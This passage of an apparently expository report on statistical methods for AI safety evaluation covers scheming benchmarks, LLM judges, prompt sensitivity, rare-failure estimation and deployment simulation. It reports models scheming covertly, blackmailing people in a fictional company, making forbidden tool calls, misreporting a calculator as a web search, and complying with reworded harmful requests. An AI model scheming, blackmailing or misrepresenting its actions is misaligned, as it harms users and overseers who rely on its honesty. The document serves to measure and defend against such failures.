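Another benchmark is more exposed to the problem because of how it was built. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They generated scenarios that gave a model a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, ran four models on them, and kept the 400 scenarios in which at least one model schemed. They then varied the goal, the hints and other conditions, and found that an explicit goal was the strongest driver of scheming. Because they had selected the scenarios with the goal present, we should expect some decline in scheming when the goal is removed. The goal probably does have a real effect, since adding it sharply increased scheming in all five models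 tested, but the selection makes the size of that effect uncertain.

None of this weakens an existence claim, because one verified failure is enough to establish it, however the tester found it. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the institute's team, applies this to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers got models to blackmail people in a fictional company. The post treats the result as strong evidence against the claim that current training reliably prevents egregious misbehaviour. But it argues that the experiment cannot show whether the models acted for the strategic reasons that theories of misalignment predict or for other reasons, such as role-play.

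### The judge as a source of error

A factor experiment can also measure how much of a safety score depends on the test itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses language models to judge whether responses are safe. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the judging instructions, and then divided the variance of the average score among its sources.

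| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

These are shares of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average, not of the variation between single ratings. Repeated ratings of the same item vary a lot at random, but this variation almost disappears from the average.

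The usual standard error measures only how much scores vary between items. In Messing's safety and political ideology applications, it was 53% to 70% smaller than a standard error that included the other sources. Adding items does not fix this. With N items, M judges and V wordings, the main parts of the variance of the average are

items / N + judges / M + (items × judges) / (N × M) + (wording × judges) / (V × M)

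where each name stands for the variance from that source. The second and fourth terms don't contain N. If a benchmark's only judge is too lenient, ten thousand items measure that judge's lenient average very precisely.

In Messing's safety data, at least 56% of the variance comes from terms that do not shrink as the number of items, N, grows. Using ten times as many items would therefore cut the standard error by only about a fifth, not by more than two thirds as the usual formula predicts. Doubling the panel to six judges would also cut it by about a fifth, provided the new judges differ from one another as much as the original three.

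More data can make the reported uncertainty more misleading. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, to simulate evaluations with a single judge and wording. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for one judge. Averaging over judges reduces the effect of their disagreements but not of errors they share. To find out whether the judges are right, an evaluator needs answers known to be correct.

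A judge distorts a comparison between systems if it favours one of them, but not if it is equally lenient towards all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this using about 350,000 judgments, with nine judges scoring responses from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 items, the smallest difference between two systems that the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four sets of items. With unlimited items, it would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points.

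How judges give their verdicts can matter more than how many judges there are. When Anand asked judges to choose between two responses instead of scoring each one, systematic disagreement between judges about the systems almost disappeared, and one judge was enough. But presentation order biased these choices, and the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

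### When the prompt matters

Messing's small figure for wording seems to conflict with studies in which a few sentences greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models would make forbidden tool calls (commands to outside software), such as requesting confidential patient records. They used three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one told it always to call the relevant tools first.

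| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouragement to use tools | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

The percentages are the shares of runs in which a model attempted no forbidden call.

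Messing varied the phrasing of the judging instructions but kept the task, rubric, answer format and judged responses the same. Cartagena and Teixeira instead varied the content of the instructions they gave the tested models. When they rephrased the user's request, naming the tools in one version and only describing the objective in the other, they found a significant difference in just one of the six models. The institute's study fits this pattern, in that changing the phrasing of user instructions had practically no effect, but telling a model to avoid misaligned behaviour had a large one.

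Still, a change that looks minor can have a large effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing's four prompt wordings accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. He had excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. He also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. A claim that wording hardly matters should therefore come with a list of the wordings tested.

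A large effect also needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a change in a model's safety. Many of the runs that Cartagena and Teixeira counted as safe contained no tool calls. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no calls in 74% of runs. For each of the six models, between 11% and 24% of the runs with at least one call contained no forbidden call. DeepSeek's odd improvement when encouraged to use tools also came from making fewer calls of every kind.

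Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated two reasons why a model might refuse more often. It may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may have become more willing to refuse overall. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt and measured both. They measured how well a model told unsafe requests from safe ones by the difference between its refusal rates on the two, on a transformed scale.

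The type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse, after setting aside the other factors, but only 8% of the variation in discrimination. For a model with about average discrimination, switching from prompts that emphasise answering to prompts that emphasise refusing would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Evidence on the newest models is limited because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

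### Effects that depend on other factors

A factor with a small average effect can have large effects at particular settings of another factor. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in which the system prompt and the user prompt were each either neutral or focused on security. The outcome was recall, the share of true cases that a detector catches. The security-focused user prompt raised recall from 52.8% to 67.4% when the system prompt was neutral, but lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7% when the system prompt was also focused on security.

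These changes nearly cancel, so the user prompt has an average effect of only 0.9 points. Alone, it accounts for under 0.1% of the variance between the four rates (its first-order index), but with interactions included, it accounts for about 16% (its total index).

Interactions can be much larger. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a record of three harmful earlier actions and asked them to choose the next one. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 chose a safe action in all 100 scenarios. Adding one sentence that told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history made them choose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the history was harmless, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios with the same sentence added. Testing the sentence only with harmless histories,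 or harmful histories only with the neutral prompt, would have made these four models look almost perfectly safe.

The regression in the institute's study has no interaction terms. The researchers tried a few interactions involving whether the action would work, found none significant, and went no further because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. That may be true of the 12 factors they varied, but the model's earlier actions were not among them.

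### Tokens and model components

The same methods also work at a smaller scale. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how much a model's answers depend on each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. The method replaces the token with others of similar meaning, samples many answers to each version of the prompt, and tests whether the distribution of answers shifts by more than chance would explain. In one legal example, the answers depended on a person's name that should have been irrelevant. Each result applies only to the prompt and replacements tested.

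In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply an index like Sobol's total index to the internal components of two small language models. They either replace a component's output with its output for another prompt or set that output to zero. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 small, an early component ranked first of 24 under replacement but ninth under zeroing. The choice of intervention affects the ranking, as the choice of input ranges does in other sensitivity analyses.

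### Combinations that nobody tried

Factor experiments can support claims about causes, such as that goal conflict raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in certain environments. They can also support claims about measurement error, such as how far a score would move with a different judge. Both kinds of claim hold only for the factor values the researchers tested, and neither gives an upper bound on how badly a system could behave.

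Even a very large experiment covers few of the possible combinations. An environment that uses all 12 of the institute's factors has about 7.4 million combinations of their values. The team ran each model about 2,500 times per environment on average, enough to try at most 0.03% of them. Without the date and the reasoning tag, which had little effect, there are still 115,200 combinations. Claude Opus 4.5 took no unsanctioned action in nine of the 11 environments, but it had only 182 to 503 runs in each of those nine. The regression can predict rates for untested combinations, but it assumes that the factors' effects add up on the log-odds scale. A strong interaction like the one in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment could make its predictions badly wrong.

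## Random testing: what a clean result establishes

When there are too many combinations to try, a tester can sample them at random. A clean result, in which no test fails, limits how often failures can occur under the distribution the tester sampled, but does not rule them out.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose each test draws an input independently and fails with probability p. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The tester can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, every p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is

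1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Exact upper bound | 3/n | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 1 in 101 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100.

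A clean result supports a claim about the failure rate under the sampled distribution. The ten-switch system usually passes all 300 random tests, and the tester can then report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.99%. This is true, but it gives no protection against someone who can use the score to search for a failure.

The bound also covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects half of them, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 520 clean results is 1.15%, not 0.57%. Even with a judge that misses nothing, one observed failure in 520 tests raises the bound to about 0.9%.

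### Which claims a clean benchmark supports

A bound of 0.57% is useful if the concern is a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, and nearly useless if it occurs once in 100,000. Kaur works out how many clean tests various claims need at different harm rates. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, so it shifts the odds in that direction. After n clean tests, the odds of the higher rate have changed by a factor of

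[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

At a harm rate of 1%, each clean test lowers those odds by about half a percent, and it takes 458 clean tests to cut them to a tenth of their starting value.

| Claim | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
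| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Recomputing the sample sizes from the formulas gives the same figures. The second row comes from solving the zero-failure bound for the number of tests, and 299 is the smallest number of clean tests that brings the bound down to 1%.

With 2,100 prompts, a clean result supports every claim in the table at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but only the twofold shift at 1 in 1,000. At lower rates it supports none, though the tester can still report the upper bound. Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as the practical limit and concludes that benchmarks can't certify safety at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. A system that causes harm once in 10,000 prompts would pass all of AdvBench 95% of the time.

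The second row does not depend on the choice of half the harm rate as the comparison, but the other three do. If the lower rate is r times p, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − r). For a tenfold shift in the odds, this gives:

| Lower rate in the comparison | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 230 | 2,302 |
| A tenth of p | 255 | 2,558 |
| Half of p | 458 | 4,602 |
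| Nine tenths of p | 2,281 | 23,004 |

Choosing a much safer alternative can at most halve the number of tests, whereas choosing one close to p can increase it without limit. The claim that AdvBench supports a tenfold shift at 1% holds only if the lower rate is below about 0.56%, so it is fairly fragile. The choice of alternative also affects which claims fall within the practical limit of 100,000 tests. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a twofold shift takes 69,315 tests if the alternative is a system that never fails. Stronger claims about harms this rare are still impractical to test, because they need more than 200,000 tests even with that alternative.

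The odds also compare only two harm rates. If a rate of 0.5% would itself be unacceptable, a tenfold shift in the odds from 1% towards 0.5% is poor evidence of safety.

Comparing two systems takes much more data than bounding the failure rate of one. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is safer than its predecessor.

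### Prompts that share a template

These calculations assume independent tests. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template by changing a name or a topic, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between the results of prompts from the same template, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

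1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by this factor. Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates, with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274, so the upper bound is roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.1, all ten prompts from one template pass with probability

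(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × … × (1 − 9p/18)

Raising this to the power of 52 and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.82%. The shortcut overcorrects in this example, but 0.82% is still over 40% higher than the bound for independent prompts. If prompts from the same template always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 52 tests, and the bound is 5.6%.

Writing more versions of the same templates soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. In this example the limit is 520.

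A published result can also leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the evaluators sampled five for each prompt. If one such response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses met that description, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

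### Failures near a given input

Random perturbation testing can measure the probability that a network fails when a single input is changed at random, given a stated distribution of changes. For an image, the changes might be camera noise or a slight rotation. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* extends this measure to the whole network by averaging the probability over natural inputs.

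This measure can separate inputs that a worst-case test treats as equal. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of two images, neither of which is robust in the worst case because each is near some image the classifier gets wrong. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the images near the first but only 1% of those near the second, so random noise will rarely fool it on the first and nearly always will on the second.

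Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, turn the probability into a pass-or-fail test. A classifier passes on an image if, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability that a random change makes it misclassify the image is below a tolerance τ. They draw changes one at a time and stop once the observed failure rate is clearly above or below τ. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 99.99%, they tested an ordinarily trained network on 1,000 small photographs:

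| Change to the image | Correct under a random change | Failure probability certified below 5% | No failure found by a grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Shift by up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |

The first column of percentages averages over images and changes, and the last column is close to a worst case for each image. For shifts, at least 17% of the images passed with a 5% tolerance even though the grid search found a shift of each one that the network misclassified.

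Testing each image separately takes a lot of computation. For small image classifiers, Han and colleagues found that the estimate settled after about 10,000 samples per image, and proposed a formula that approximates it with less computation. Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 2,420 to 9,950 samples per image on larger networks, at a higher confidence level.

If a tester commits to 180 samples and all of them pass, the zero-failure bound shows a failure probability below 5% with 99.99% confidence, because 0.95¹⁸⁰ is just under 0.0001. The formula in *PRoA* needs about 3,800 clean samples for the same claim, partly because the number of samples isn't fixed in advance. A tester who checks after every sample has many chances to stop on a run of passes that happened by chance, so the formula has to allow a wider margin. It also relies on a general inequality that doesn't get tighter when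 failures are rare. However, the method can still certify an image after some failures, and it can stop early on an image that clearly fails.

### Random changes to prompts

For a language model, the neighbourhood of a prompt might consist of rewordings with the same meaning. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took harmful requests that two older OpenAI models had refused and ran 25 independent rewordings of each.

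| Model | Requests | Rewordings that drew full or partial compliance | Requests with at least one such rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 5.3% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 4.4% | 28% |

The failures were heavily concentrated in some requests. If every rewording had the same independent chance of failure, about 74% of the requests to GPT-4.1 would have failed at least once, but only 32% did. Those that failed averaged about four failures each. A beta-binomial model fits GPT-4.1's results with a within-request correlation (ρ) of about 0.25, which gives a design effect of 7. The 1,649 runs therefore give about as much information about the average failure rate as 236 independent runs would.

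Heverin concludes that tests with a single wording overestimate safety. Such tests can't show that a refusal is stable, and even 25 clean rewordings only limit the failure probability around one request to 11%. But the two compliance rates apply to the experiment's mix of rewordings, which came from strategies that attackers commonly use, and not to the wordings of ordinary users. An earlier paper, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested changes with no strategy behind them and found that 25 random edits per request raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points in safety-trained models.

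A model's safety decision can change even when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, or 27% when a different judge was used. A benchmark that samples one response per prompt would miss many of these cases.

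The result also depends on which changes the tester allows. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that four models performed well under surface changes to reasoning problems but badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or an impossible premise. A low failure rate under typing errors is therefore little reason to expect a low rate under contradictory instructions.

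The choice of test material can also affect the rate. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested 200 examples per task with 200 random changes to each, such as altered formatting or keyboard typos. They kept only tasks on which such changes lowered performance by more than 1%. This suited their goal of repairing fragile models, but it means their results can't show how common fragility is. The 40,000 runs per task also come from only 200 examples, so if ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 1,900 independent runs.

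### When nobody is attacking

Random perturbation testing is best justified when changes to the input arise by accident. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans containing random noise from the imaging equipment. One network withstands every small change on 80% of scans but is often wrong under noise on the rest. If it is wrong half the time on those scans, it misdiagnoses 10% of patients. A second network withstands every small change on far fewer scans, but it is right 95% of the time under random noise and so misdiagnoses only 5% of patients. A hospital with no attackers should prefer the second network, even though it does worse on the worst-case measure.

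The choice of measure can reverse a ranking in practice too. The same paper compares networks trained in different ways on small photographs, using random noise and a worst-case search with the same limit on how far each pixel could change:

| Training | Correct under random noise | Correct under worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| Against a worst-case search | 88.1% | 40.1% |

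Training with random noise gave the best result under noise but almost no protection against the search. Training against the search protected the network but lowered its result under noise by about four percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues add that requiring zero failures is often unrealistic. Wireless networks lose some messages even when the hardware works properly, and engineers accept this if the loss rate is low enough.

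Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is useful even without an attacker, because random testing is so unlikely to catch a one-in-a-billion failure. If a capable adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, they argue, this is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave by chance either. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search, but random testing cannot easily replace it. Bounding a failure rate at one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests, unless the tester uses methods that steer the sampling towards failures.

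Whether the difference matters depends on how often people use the system and how bad a failure would be. At this rate, a system used a billion times a day would fail about once a day. That is negligible if a failure means one mislabelled photograph, but unacceptable if it could kill many people. The case for relying on the average is therefore weaker the more harm a single failure could do.

### Sampling from real conversations

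A clean result bounds the failure rate only under the test distribution. Kaur points out that it does not bound the rate in real use without an assumption connecting the test distribution to the inputs users supply, because the failures could lie among inputs that are common in use but very rare in the test. OpenAI tries to reduce this gap by sampling its test inputs from real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur in the new model's real traffic. After release,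 they repeat the measurement on that traffic and compare the result with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. When asked, GPT-5.2 also classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional evaluations.

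The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more useful for the categories whose rates changed substantially, which matter most for a release decision, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11. Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

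The largest error shows why a confidence bound is not enough. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. At the forecast rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain about three cases, giving a 95% upper bound of about 4 per 100,000, so sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

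Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which take actions through software tools, because testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. Once this model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a checker could no longer reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones.

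The main study's sample also left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may use a new model differently from the old one. Outside researchers can't access the private conversations, but a public collection of older chats still gave useful forecasts, with an average error of 2.44-fold compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data.

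Even if the test conversations are perfectly realistic, their number limits which failures the method can detect. OpenAI states that these experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing.

Auditors have to see a new kind of misbehaviour more than once to discover it. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, they assumed that they would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. This gave a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten would be very unlikely. The zero-failure bound for the same number of conversations is lower, at 1 in 234,000, but it applies to a known behaviour that a judge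 can recognise every time.

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. It would still happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. For such failures, OpenAI continues to rely on adversarial testing and on analysis aimed at specific rare risks.

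## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A model that fails once per million queries will fail about 1,000 times in a billion, and language models already answer billions of queries a day. Testing that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer who wants to know whether failures occur once in a million queries or once in a billion needs an estimate. Estimating a small failure probability p to within 10% by direct sampling requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p tests. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 100 billion tests, the figure that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

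Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They have extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small test, sampled from a less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference, and estimated the chance of reaching the failure through a series of less severe events.

Some of these failures are rare because the query is unusual, and others because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to an ordinary query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 313 harmful requests. They first had each model answer each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

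| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge, which is another language model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the tested model never failed. Every method below has this problem, because an estimated failure rate of one in a million is unreliable if the judge wrongly flags harmless answers more often than that.

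### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has drawn only refusals so far may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001. Their forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
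2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel shape, gives this line. Suppose that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the riskiest has 10⁻⁴, and the other eight fall on the line between them. The exponent halves as the share of queries drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the line continues, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold drop, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest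 of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000.

The same fit also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and of the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability. With 100,000 queries at 10⁻⁵ each, it is 63%.

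Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the results for larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

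| Quantity forecast | Average error of the Gumbel fit, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecasts for the riskiest query were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, and an underestimate gives false reassurance. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than one order of magnitude were off by at least 3.5 on average.

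Most of these tests measured the probability of a model producing one fixed sentence of instructions, which can be computed directly from its token probabilities. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

The larger sets were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets and came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they have not checked this. They also did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model, or users whose queries differ from those in the test.

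### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution q in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where p is the distribution of interest. On average this equals the true failure probability, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

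The ten-switch system fails only when all ten switches are on. If the tester turns each switch on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 35% of tests fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.0028. Multiplying the two gives the correct failure probability, 1/1,024. This method needs about 190 tests for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 100,000 for plain random testing.

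The tester has to change the probabilities in a way that makes failures more likely. If each switch is on only 10% of the time, a failure has a one-in-ten-billion chance of occurring and a weight of nearly ten million. The estimate is still correct on average, but almost every batch of tests would give zero.

Angell and colleagues push a language model towards harmful answers by changing its activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. They subtract the average activations for safe examples from the average for unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. If the push is too strong, the model produces answers that the original would hardly ever give, which makes the importance weights erratic. To limit this, they blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first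 few tokens. They choose the best combination of settings by testing on a tenth of the requests.

With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling across their benchmarks with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they took their reference values from 10,000 answers per request, which contain only one failure on average when the probability is 1 in 10,000. They also excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. Their estimates for much rarer failures, some as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², therefore have no independent check.

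The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building an altered one. They periodically shift their sampling toward partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. But they judge that likelihood from the model's internal representations, so they need access to the model's internals too.

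Importance sampling can also miss a whole group of failures. Suppose the ten-switch system also fails when all the switches are off, which doubles its failure probability to 2/1,024. A tester who turns each switch on with probability 0.9 will almost never see the second failure. The estimate will settle near 1/1,024, half the true value, with a small standard error. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and warn that a tester cannot rule it out by checking the weights in a sample, because the missed failures are not in the sample.

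### Approaching the failure in stages

Subset simulation divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and F_m is the failure, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

For the ten switches, the chance that at least seven are on is 176/1,024. If at least seven are on, the chance that at least nine are on is 11/176. If at least nine are on, the chance that all ten are on is 1/11. The product of these three probabilities is 1/1,024, but each is above 6%.

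Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a tool called RARETRAP. It needs only a model's responses, so it works on commercial models. The two behaviours they study are answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely, both of which waste computing power. The procedure is:

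1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a stated distribution and score the severity of each response, for example by its length.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe 10% of responses reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until the set has 1,000 members again. This takes 900 new runs. The rule for making changes is designed to keep prompts in the same proportions as in the original distribution, among those above the threshold.
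4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the set reaches the target severity, then multiply the shares.

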